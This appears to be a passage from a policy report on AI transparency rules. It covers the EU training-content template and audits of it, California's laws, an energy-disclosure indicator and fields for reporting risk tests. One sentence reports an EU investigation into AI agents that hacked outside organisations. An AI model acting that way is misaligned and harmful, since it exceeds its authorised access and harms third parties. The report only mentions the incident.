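Shen and colleagues divide verification into precision and recall. Precision means that the developer really used the data it shows an auditor. The auditor can test this by checking whether the model predicts those passages better than similar text it hasn't trained on. Recall means that the developer has shown all the data it used, which is much harder to establish because the auditor has to know which missing texts to look for.

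### What a rule could ask for now

| Readiness | Quantities | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for a number | Total and active parameters; tokens processed; chip type and chip-hours; compute for pre-training | Only choices that a regulator can write down, such as a reference tokenizer |
| Needs an agreed method first | Compute across all stages; test scores; train-test overlap; the share of conversations that break a defined rule | Rules on synthetic data and graders; a fixed test setup; a matching rule; common categories and trained reviewers |
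| Suits a structured description | The models that a developer distilled or bought data from; rare and severe misuse; how a particular work may have influenced a model | A unit in which the answers would mean the same thing for every developer |

A rule on compute should require developers to report the inputs as well as the total. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which tracks pre-training disclosures from one model release to the next, already includes indicators for chip type and for chip-hours to one significant figure. If developers also report active parameters and tokens processed, anyone can recalculate the total when the counting rules change. One significant figure is also about right for the total, given an error margin of 30%.

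When there is no agreed method for measuring a quantity, developers can still report a number and state the method they used, as IBM did for its compute. But a regulator shouldn't rank or fine companies on those numbers until all the companies have used the same method.

Membership could eventually move up the table if a regulator chose one matching rule, accepted that it would sometimes be wrong, and required every developer to run it. The results would be comparable, but they would measure how much of the novelist's text was in the data rather than how much the model had learned from it.

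## Whether prescribed formats produce more useful disclosures

Developers can give useless answers even when a regulator asks for measurable information. The EU's public summary of training content is probably the best test of whether a prescribed template helps, because every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must use the same one. The European Commission published the six-page template in July 2025, and it has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the template is mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice.

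### What the template requires

| Part of the template | What the developer must give | How exact the answer must be |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | The amount of text, images, audio and video | One of three ranges for each |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets; a description of the others | "Large" means over 3% of the public data of that type |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for what types of data | Yes or no; no names |
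| Other private datasets | Names, if the public already knows them; otherwise a description | No sizes |
| Scraped data | Crawler names, behaviour and dates; the kinds of website; the top 10% of domains | Domains ranked by the amount of content scraped |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions, and from which products | Yes or no, with a description |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Names, if those models are on the market |
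| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | A description |

For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Developers count the data after filtering and before training, so Alder and Birch would both count the 12 trillion tokens they kept, not the 40 trillion they collected. This rule settles which tokens to count, but the ranges are so broad that a company with 100 trillion tokens would report the same one as Alder. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared summaries for 11 models and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same range as SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters.

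The rule for public datasets is better. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the total, so the list stays short. The template also forbids developers from splitting a dataset to get below that threshold.

The domain list could be the most useful part for publishers. If Alder scraped 5 million domains, it would have to list the 500,000 that supplied the most content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a small firm that scraped as many would list only 1,000. Alder's list would probably include a newspaper with a large archive but not the novelist's personal website, which has a dozen pages.

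This rule also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive that counts as a public dataset. If Alder runs its own crawler and Birch downloads the same pages from Common Crawl, Alder has to list 500,000 domains, while Birch can just name Common Crawl.

### What rights holders did not get

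More than 430 people and organisations responded to the Commission's consultation on the template, and many rights holders were unhappy with the result. The European Federation of Journalists had repeatedly called for more detailed duties, and in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) it joined other media and creative groups in criticising the final template.

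The biggest omission is a list of individual works. The European Commission argues that the Act requires only a "summary", so a list of works would go beyond the law. It also left out the exact mix of data sources, to protect trade secrets. It left out the names of licensed datasets because, it says, the rights holders are parties to those licences and already know, but a publisher can license a book without telling its author.

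The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain outside the top 10%. This is close to what the novelist needs, but it is voluntary and covers websites rather than books. The Law Society Gazette's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* concludes that the template may disappoint anyone who wants to identify and license specific works.

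### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, carried out the first audit of these summaries. In January 2026 they searched with search engines and AI search tools, then checked model pages, company legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. They then used a database of open models to identify more developers, and found four summaries. They also graded a file about Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but didn't claim to be the official summary.

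Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives contact details and whether those details lead to someone specific. They score each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiply the score by a weight between 1 and 25 (*Methodology*). In a section with two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the first would get 25 of 26 points, or 96%, while one that answered only the second would get 4%.

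Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a "transparency" score, and those about accessibility and comprehension count towards a "usefulness" score. Grades run from A+ (95% or more) to F (less than 25%).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
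| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The four good scores show that a small organisation can complete the template well. They are weaker evidence about large companies, because the template is easier for developers with simpler data. Developers are not marked down for questions that don't apply to them. Apertus's developers had no crawler of their own, so they did not have to provide a domain list. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

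A low grade also doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclosed more than the minimum. They generally assumed that answers were true unless the summary contradicted itself. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is less rigorous than having two people score it independently. The researchers also judged usefulness themselves. They did not test whether a novelist or a privacy regulator could use the summaries, and they acknowledge that they still need to check the method with such readers.

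### From five summaries to 80

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the audit. By 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the lab had found 39 summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80, of which it has graded 64. Results for some of the main developers are:

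| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | B and C+ | C+ |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ to C | D+ |
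| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+ to D |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ to D | C to F |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | 1 | D | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and Adobe was the only large company behind any of those 11. Another 27 earned a D+ or worse. Most companies seem to fill in the form just well enough to show they did it, without giving readers information they can act on.

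The exact grades deserve some caution because they depend on how the lab combines the sections. The paper describes an average of the section scores, but the published totals pool all the points, so sections with more heavily weighted questions count for more. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's model gets 47.5% for usefulness, a D+, but a simple average of its eight section scores would be 58.3%, a C.

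The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. Google accounts for 14 of them, though it publishes one summary for a whole "family" of models, which makes it hard to tell which models each summary is meant to cover. IBM has four models on the list, even though it scored a record 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Apparently, a company can answer a long voluntary questionnaire in detail without publishing a short mandatory form where researchers can find it.

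### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of the large developers' summaries. OpenAI filled in almost every field and ticked the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. Some answers are informative. OpenAI names three of its own models that generated synthetic data and says it used interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings.

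In other answers, OpenAI avoids the question. The template asks for domain names and gives "example.com" as a sample answer, but OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI added an "Other" box to the yes and no boxes and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships "may include" access to private archives.

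OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing, partly because of the template. It has one question about interactions with "the AI model" and another about the developer's other products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, giving ChatGPT as an example. A reader who saw only the first answer would probably conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats.

The template's precise rules make it possible to question the answers. OpenAI says it used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only one, Common Crawl, for text. That list can be complete only if no public image dataset exceeded 3% of the images, which would require at least 34 image datasets, and the same is true of audio and video. This is possible, but a regulator could reasonably ask to see the full list. OpenAI also says its crawling ran from "approximately March 2013" to May 2026, but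 the company was founded in December 2015 and names only its own crawler. The earliest pages presumably came from someone else's crawler.

The AI Accountability Lab found similar faults across the industry in August:

- Summaries were hard to find. OpenAI linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act.
- Most developers named Common Crawl but not which version they used. New versions come out regularly, so readers couldn't tell which pages were included.
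- No developer listed the domains that it had scraped.
- Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so a website owner wouldn't know which one to block.
- Vague wording made it unclear what developers had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content.

GPT-5.5's section scores suggest that specific questions can help. Its summary scored 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data, where the template requires model names, but only 35% on private datasets, where a general description is enough. However, OpenAI loses very little by naming its own models, while describing its private data might help a competitor or a plaintiff. The public dataset section also requires names, and the summary scored only 50% there.

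### What changed when enforcement began

The largest developers did not use the template for most of its first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that they were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish first, and that they might be reluctant to admit that they all trained on much the same public data. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that the leading developers had still published nothing.

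Some developers started publishing summaries in the months before August. When Maynard compared summaries that summer, shortly before enforcement began, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each published at least one. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not, but all three had done so by 7 August. At that point the lab knew of only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

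The change is clearest in OpenAI's dates. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start fining companies. The summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before the model went on sale in Europe. The form's fields and size ranges did not change during this time, so improvements to the form can't explain why companies started using it. The prospect of fines is the most likely reason, though companies may also have needed time to prepare or waited to see what others wrote.

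Enforcement has not yet improved the summaries' content much. OpenAI's summaries from June, July and September 2026 all received the same grades, C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

This may change as the AI Office uses its powers. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also set up a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The AI Accountability Lab says the office is investigating whether companies have complied with the rules on summaries.

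The AI Office has more urgent work than checking the summaries. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Act doesn't expect it to check whether particular works are in the data.

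Models released before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might describe new models as updates to old ones to use this grace period.

### California's rules without a form

California's AB 2013 requires many of the same companies to describe the same training data, but without an official form. Google's single statement under AB 2013 covers all its generative AI services. In the EU, Google had to tick a size range for each type of data, and its summaries cover narrower groups of models. This is a modest improvement. Maynard found that Google had answered only three of the template's six questions about sources. Still, readers can see the three blanks, whereas they could easily miss an omission from a free-form statement.

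xAI has treated the two laws very differently. It went to court to avoid revealing the sources and sizes of its datasets under AB 2013, but in Europe it has published at least two summaries on the official template. The form may have helped, since it requires only a broad range for size and tells companies what they can leave out. But the EU's fines can be much larger than California's likely penalties, and xAI had arguments under the US Constitution that it couldn't use in Europe. The comparison can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of these differences.

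SB 53 leaves even more to the company, because beyond a few basic fields it prescribes no format for safety frameworks or summaries of risk assessments. Blankvoort and colleagues could check whether each company had filled in the template's fields. Anyone grading California's safety reports in the same way would first have to decide what a good report contains, and the companies could dispute every criterion. Even thorough reports could be hard to compare, because they might have no figures in common.

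Martino Lena suggests giving safety reports some structure without prescribing tests. Developers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these decisions as choices. She proposes a public list of such decisions, so that each company has to state what it decided. Readers could then see that one company stopped testing after a month and another after an afternoon, even if the two used different tests.

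### Forms for numbers, and sample answers

The EU's Digital Services Act got large platforms to publish numbers before the Commission had prescribed a reporting template, because the statute itself named specific facts to disclose. In the first round of reports, the platforms gave error rates for their content moderation, and X broke down its moderators by language.

The Commission adopted reporting templates in 2024, one for figures and one for explanations. Anthropic has completed both for Claude.ai, covering May to December 2025. Common templates should make it easier to compare companies because everyone fills in the same cells. But templates can't make companies search equally hard for violations, so Alder's figure would still be ten times Birch's.

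Sample answers are an easier way to standardise disclosures. Companies' answers became more uniform when the Foundation Model Transparency Index added samples in 2025. It is unclear how much of the change came from the samples, because the Index team also rewrote most of its questions that year, and the companies that wrote reports had volunteered and corresponded with the team about their scores. OpenAI had a sample domain name to follow when it completed the EU template, but it still described kinds of website. Samples probably help companies that want to answer but don't know how much detail to give, though they do little about companies that would prefer not to answer.

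Standard forms also help people who check disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* draws on a help page, a system card and other sources to answer a question about Anthropic's web crawler. The EU template puts the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour in one place, so an auditor only has to find one document.

Software could do some of the checking. Blankvoort and colleagues mention a Hugging Face tool that assesses model cards by their section titles. Such a tool could detect a missing section, but it would pass OpenAI's answer about domains because the field isn't empty. A slightly better program could check whether the field contained any domain names, but neither could verify that the names were correct.

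### Which faults a better form could cure

| Fault | What would help |
|---|---|
| Most large models fall in the top size range | More ranges, or a figure |
| Developers name Common Crawl without the version | A field for the version |
| A developer says that it "may" take certain steps | A list of steps, each with a yes or no |
| Readers can't tell whether a company trained on chats | One clear question about conversations with its chatbots |
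| Summaries are scattered across company websites | An official website that hosts all of them |
| Developers give kinds of website instead of domain names | Enforcement |
| Developers don't name their crawlers or the exact models covered | Enforcement |
| A developer publishes no summary | Enforcement |
| An answer is false | Enforcement, with access to the developer's records |

The template already requires domain names, crawler names and exact model names, so rewriting those instructions would achieve little. An online form could make some of them harder to ignore. It could reject blank fields, limit some answers to yes or no, and accept the domain list only as a file of web addresses. The Commission said in 2025 that it aimed to provide the template as an online form. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggests combining such a form with a central website for all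 the summaries, providing a guide to what each field should contain, and testing the form with its intended users.

The Act limits how structured the form can become. One of its recitals says developers should be able to provide the summary "in narrative form", and Blankvoort and colleagues found that this format made the summaries harder to compare. The Commission could probably add tick boxes and finer ranges without contradicting the recital, but replacing most of the prose with figures would be harder to justify.

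The AI Office couldn't tell from even a perfect online form whether Alder had left a pirate library off its list of 500,000 domains. It might find out from Alder's crawler logs, since it can now request such documents. The novelist would still learn only that Alder had scraped the pirate library, because neither a better form nor stricter enforcement of the current one would require Alder to say whether it had taken her book.

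## How a regulator could turn a broad duty into indicators

A regulator is less likely to end up with a form that fails the novelist if it decides who will use the answers before it designs the questions. It could work through eight steps:

| Step | What the regulator does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Names a decision and the person who will make it | Shen and colleagues, who start from each aim of disclosure |
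| Item | Picks the fact that could change that decision | Shen and colleagues; the Index's indicators |
| Measurement | Fixes the unit, boundary, method and precision | Bommasani and colleagues, who want standard items and stated methods |
| Recipient | Decides who sees the answer, and when | The EU's Model Documentation Form |
| Gaps | Says what a developer must write if it doesn't know the answer or won't give it | Wan and colleagues for "unknown"; Bommasani and colleagues for "withheld" |
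| Check | Attaches a way to find false answers | Shen and colleagues |
| Pilot | Tries the wording on real answers | Synthesis, adapted from the Index's double scoring |
| Revision | Sets a date for changing or dropping the indicator | Synthesis, adapted from the Index's 2025 rewrite |

The order is also a synthesis, and no regulator has tested the whole procedure.

### Who needs an energy figure

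The AI Act requires developers to document energy figures but doesn't specify how anyone should use them. At least two groups could use them, but each needs different figures.

A German city choosing a model might want to keep its electricity use down. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared 39 models for use in the German public sector and included energy among their criteria. The city needs to know how much electricity a model uses for a task such as summarising a planning document, and a figure for the energy used in training would be of very little help. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) calls on the leading developers to publish task-specific figures that outsiders can verify.

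The European Commission must report by August 2028 on progress towards energy standards for AI, and the report may lead to binding measures, according to the Green Software Foundation, which promotes lower-emission software. To decide whether such measures are necessary, the Commission needs to know how much electricity developers use to build models and how fast that amount is growing. The indicator below therefore covers the electricity used to build a model, including the experiments.

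### What Llama 4's 5.2 gigawatt-hours leave out

Meta published most of what a reader needs to estimate the electricity for Llama 4's processors. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta used 7.38 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on chips with a maximum power of 700 watts:

> 7.38 million hours × 700 watts ≈ 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 5.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

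The Index gave Meta no point for energy because watts measure the rate at which a chip uses electricity, not the total. Even the total of 5.2 GWh covers only the processors during the pre-training of two models, Scout and Maverick. Meta's table omits Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used as a teacher for both. Meta says it adjusted the power figure for the data centre's overheads, but 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum, so it is unclear what the adjustment was.

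The classic study of the missing parts concerns BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international research project trained in France in 2022. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, calculated the processors' electricity in the same way, from hours and maximum power. They then measured the computing cluster with the servers off, with the servers on but idle, and during training. Scaling their results up to Llama 4 gives a rough idea of what its figure omits:

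| Part | BLOOM | Llama 4 at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Processors at maximum power | 433 megawatt-hours (MWh) | 5,200 MWh |
| Power that servers draw even when idle | 64 kilowatts for every 109 of computing | 3,000 MWh more |
| Cooling, network and other infrastructure | 27 kilowatts for every 109 of computing | 1,300 MWh more |
| Other models, evaluation and data processing | 730 MWh, for processors alone | 8,700 MWh more |
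| Making the hardware | 11.2 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | 76 tonnes, scaled by GPU-hours |

The 5.2 GWh becomes about 9.5 GWh with servers and cooling included. This is probably too high if Meta's data centre was like BLOOM's, because a chip's maximum power already includes what it draws when idle. BLOOM's whole cluster drew 200 kilowatts during training, or about 570 MWh over 118 days, which is only 1.3 times the figure for the processors. The same ratio would put Llama 4 at 6.8 GWh.

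In a more recent study, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the electricity used by the GPUs that trained Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The GPUs were the same type that Meta used. They multiplied the result by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads. The final training runs used about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour. At that rate, training Llama 4 would have used 9.7 GWh. The runs that Meta reported therefore probably used between 7 and 10 GWh, but only readings from Meta's electricity meters could confirm this.

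A regulator should list the equipment whose power use counts, because "including overheads" could mean idle servers alone or cooling and networks as well. Even careful researchers can leave this unclear. Luccioni and colleagues measured the power for cooling and networks, but judging by the arithmetic, their total for BLOOM seems to include only the processors and the idle servers.

Failed runs and experiments add much more. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the processor electricity in the whole project. Olmo 3's final runs used about 1.9 GWh of a total 12.3 GWh, which included experiments, failed runs and generating synthetic data. If Llama 4's final runs took 9.5 GWh, the whole project would have taken about 25 GWh at BLOOM's ratio and 60 GWh at Olmo 3's. Meta may have been more or less efficient than either, so a regulator can't estimate the additional electricity from the final runs and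 has to ask for it.

The regulator should also ask for megawatt-hours, since percentages are easy to misread. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that developing an earlier set of models had about 50% of the impact of training them, or a third of the combined impact. The 2026 study describes the same result as about 50% of total compute.

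### Choosing a method

Developers can calculate energy use in several ways, some much less accurate than others. The Index's sample answer divides training compute by a conversion factor of 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOP per MWh. Llama 4's parameter and token counts imply about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this method gives 1.7 GWh, a third of the figure from GPU-hours. The factor is for Nvidia's older A100 chip. At that chip's maximum power of 400 watts, the factor implies 416 trillion operations per second, more than the chip's ordinary peak of 312 trillion. A regulator that copied the sample into a form would encourage every developer to underreport its energy use.

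Multiplying hours by maximum power gives a better estimate, but it still relies on a guess about how hard the chips worked. In the 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues recorded power many times a second and found that it swung between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum. Reinforcement learning makes the guess harder. When the Olmo 3 team used it to train its reasoning models, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for other chips to generate answers.

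Metering electricity use avoids the need to guess it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) describes how Google measures the energy that its Gemini app uses to answer prompts. Google records the power at each server's power supply and multiplies it by the time and by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. The same method would work for measuring the energy used in training.

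Small developers may not have access to such meters. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compared energy estimates from software, including CodeCarbon, with external measurements. The estimates were roughly right, but the errors grew as models became more complex. Such estimates are accurate enough for a small company fine-tuning a model, but are a poor basis for comparing the largest developers.

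### 1,999 tonnes or zero

Meta reported two totals for Llama 4's greenhouse gas emissions, 1,999 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and zero. The first is "location-based" and reflects the average emissions of the grid that supplied the electricity. The second is "market-based" and accounts for Meta's purchases of clean electricity. Meta says it matched all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Both totals can be correct, but if a rule required companies to report only "carbon emissions", Meta could choose zero while a competitor with identical data centres reported thousands of tonnes.

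The AI Act requires energy figures, not carbon figures. The Commission is considering a label that would cover both, though MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reported that the Act gives it no legal basis for one. If the Commission did ask for carbon, this wording would settle which total to report:

> The developer reports location-based emissions in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. For each data centre, it multiplies electricity use by the regulator's published average emissions rate for the regional grid in the year of training. It does not subtract offsets, certificates or purchases of clean electricity. It may report market-based emissions on a separate line if it lists the contracts behind them.

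The regulator should publish the grid averages itself, because developers have used different ones. Morrison and colleagues note in the 2025 study that Meta used a national average for its first Llama model, didn't specify a figure for the second, and used a regional average for the third. Llama 4's 1,999 tonnes work out to 0.387 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of processor electricity. That is close to the US average of 0.385 in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first model, so Meta may have returned to a national average.

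Outsiders who don't know where a model was trained can badly misjudge its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's carbon footprint at 220 tonnes, instead of the published 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the training location and electricity source. BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT, a similar model from Meta, but caused about a third of the emissions because France's grid is mostly low-carbon. Energy use is therefore a better measure than emissions for comparing how efficiently two companies train models.

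Emissions from making the hardware should be reported separately. They were 22% of BLOOM's total, a high share mainly because its electricity was so clean. Applying that share to Llama 4 would give more than 500 tonnes. Using BLOOM's hardware emissions per GPU-hour instead gives 76 tonnes, and the rate in the Olmo 3 study gives 96. Both rates are rough because Nvidia doesn't publish the footprint of its chips.

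A reported zero for water use can also be ambiguous. The Olmo 3 team's data centre used no water for cooling, but the power stations that supplied it used almost 16 million litres. A water indicator would have to specify whether to include water used by power stations.

### The finished energy indicator

The Commission also needs a rule for developers that say they don't know. The Code of Practice excuses missing energy data in some cases, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is similarly lenient. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the EU Ombudsman about the Code's exemption, arguing that it violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable.

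A better rule would use a standard estimate when a measurement is missing. Annex XI already lets developers estimate an unknown energy figure from the computing resources they used. A company that rents chips knows how many hours it paid for, so it could multiply those hours by the chips' maximum power and then by two. This would give 10.3 GWh for Llama 4, a little above the likely range. The multiplier should be slightly too high, so that developers have a reason to get real measurements from their suppliers.

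| Part | Content for this indicator |
|---|---|
| Name | Electricity used to build the model |
| Purpose | To help the Commission decide whether AI training needs binding energy rules |
| Definition | Two figures in MWh: (A) the final run and (B) all other work on the model |
| Boundary of A | Every training stage that produced the released model, including restarts and the time that reserved chips spent waiting |
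| Boundary of B | Experiments, failed runs, trial models, synthetic data, and any teacher model, which the developer names |
| Equipment | Processors, the rest of the servers, storage, networks and cooling; not the making of hardware or the running of the finished model |
| Shared work | If the work served several models, the developer reports it once and lists the models |
| Method | Electricity measured at the servers' power supplies, multiplied by the data centre's average PUE for those months |
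| Precision | Two significant figures if measured, one if estimated |
| Timing | On the day of release, and again after any training that adds more than 10% to A |
| Recipient | The AI Office and national authorities; the AI Office publishes totals for the industry |
| Unknown | GPU-hours × maximum power × 2, with the name of the supplier that lacks or refuses to share the measurement |
| Withheld | Not allowed for the AI Office; the developer may ask it to keep a figure out of published breakdowns |
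| Check | Electricity and cloud invoices for every model; recalculation from the raw logs for a random sample |
| Example | A: 9,500 MWh, measured. B: 30,000 MWh, estimated, including 8,000 MWh for the teacher model Alder-XL |

Sending the figures only to regulators follows the EU's form and protects developers that worry about revealing their training compute. It also withholds the figures from companies that run open-weight models, and *VERA* (2026) points out that these companies may be unable to observe how much energy the training took. They don't make the decision this indicator is meant to inform, but a regulator that wanted to help them would choose a wider recipient tier.

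### Why a risk assessment needs several fields

Suppose California wants SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to help state officials and outside experts decide which assessments to question. One number from each developer, such as how often its model succeeded at a dangerous task, probably wouldn't be enough.

Alder reports that its model broke into a simulated company network in 6% of attempts, and Birch reports 0%. Alder's model succeeded in three of 50 attempts with the safeguards off, while Birch's failed in all 20 attempts with the safeguards on. Even if the conditions had been the same, Birch's result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and the 95% confidence interval for Alder's rate runs from about 2% to 16%. A reader can learn almost nothing from these results about which model is more dangerous, and a law that required only the percentage would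 reward Birch for testing less.

A short set of fields would show the problem:

| Field | What the developer states | Alder's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version it tested, the version it released, and any changes between them | Tested the version of 3 March; released it on 20 April after more safety training |
| Test | The harm in question, the task, and where to find the test | Cyberattack; break into a simulated company network; private test |
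| Conditions | Safeguards, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and money | Safeguards off; standard hacking tools; 50 attempts of up to ten hours each |
| Result | Successes and attempts, with a confidence interval | 3 of 50; 2% to 16% |
| Threshold | The level that would change the developer's decision, when it set that level, and what it would do | 10%, set in January; would delay release |
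| Outside evaluator | Name, access, who paid, and whether the evaluator may publish | Cedar Labs; three weeks with the full model; Alder paid; may publish |
| Decision | What the developer did and what it didn't test | Released with safeguards; didn't test several copies working together |

An official reading Alder's answers can see that the result is below the threshold but its interval extends above it, and can ask for more attempts. The official can also ask whether the extra training after 3 March changed anything. Without the date of the threshold, nobody could tell whether Alder set the threshold after seeing the result.

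The selection of fields is a synthesis, but developers already disclose some of this information. In the 2025 Index by Wan and colleagues, nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, seven published thresholds for unacceptable risk, and five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

The "unknown" and "withheld" rules need different wording here than they do for energy. A developer that didn't run a test has no standard estimate to report instead, so it should write "not tested" and explain why. Security may justify redacting the task, with a note of what is missing, but it rarely justifies redacting the number of attempts.

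These fields make results easier to question, but ranking the results would require a common test, because Alder's and Birch's networks may be nothing alike. California would have to amend SB 53 to require these fields, or persuade developers to adopt them.

### Trying the wording on two readers

A regulator can cheaply test whether an indicator is clear by having two staff members separately judge whether each of a set of real answers is adequate. The Index team did this for 1,300 judgements in 2025, and its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in each of the two earlier editions. Clearer wording may explain the rise, though the companies and most of the questions also changed.

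Two people can agree often by luck, particularly if they fail most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The average final score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, so suppose that each scorer passed 41% of the answers. By chance they would both pass some and both fail others:

> agreement by chance = 0.41² + 0.59² ≈ 0.516
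>
> kappa = (0.894 − 0.516) ÷ (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.78

This is good agreement, but the true figure was probably a little lower because the scorers scored the answers before the companies replied. Those replies raised scores by almost 10 points on average. If each scorer passed about 31% of answers at first, kappa is 0.75.

A regulator should pay more attention to agreement on each indicator than to average agreement. Across 13 companies and 100 indicators, the scorers disagreed 138 times, or about 1.4 times per indicator, but the disagreements may not have been spread evenly. Indicators that every company obviously passed or failed would raise the average and hide a few on which the scorers agreed no more often than chance.

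Suppose the two scorers disagree about energy for six of 13 companies. The pattern would suggest what to fix:

- If one scorer passed all six and the other failed them, the wording probably has two reasonable readings. Meta's answer for Llama 4 could cause this, because a lenient reader might accept watts and hours from which anyone can calculate the energy. A note saying "the developer must state the total" would settle it.
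- If all six companies rent their chips, the rule probably doesn't deal clearly with measurements that a supplier holds.
- If there is no pattern, the answers may be too vague to judge, or the scorers may need training.

With only 13 answers, one disagreement changes the agreement rate by almost eight percentage points, so the regulator should collect more answers or write some realistic ones itself.

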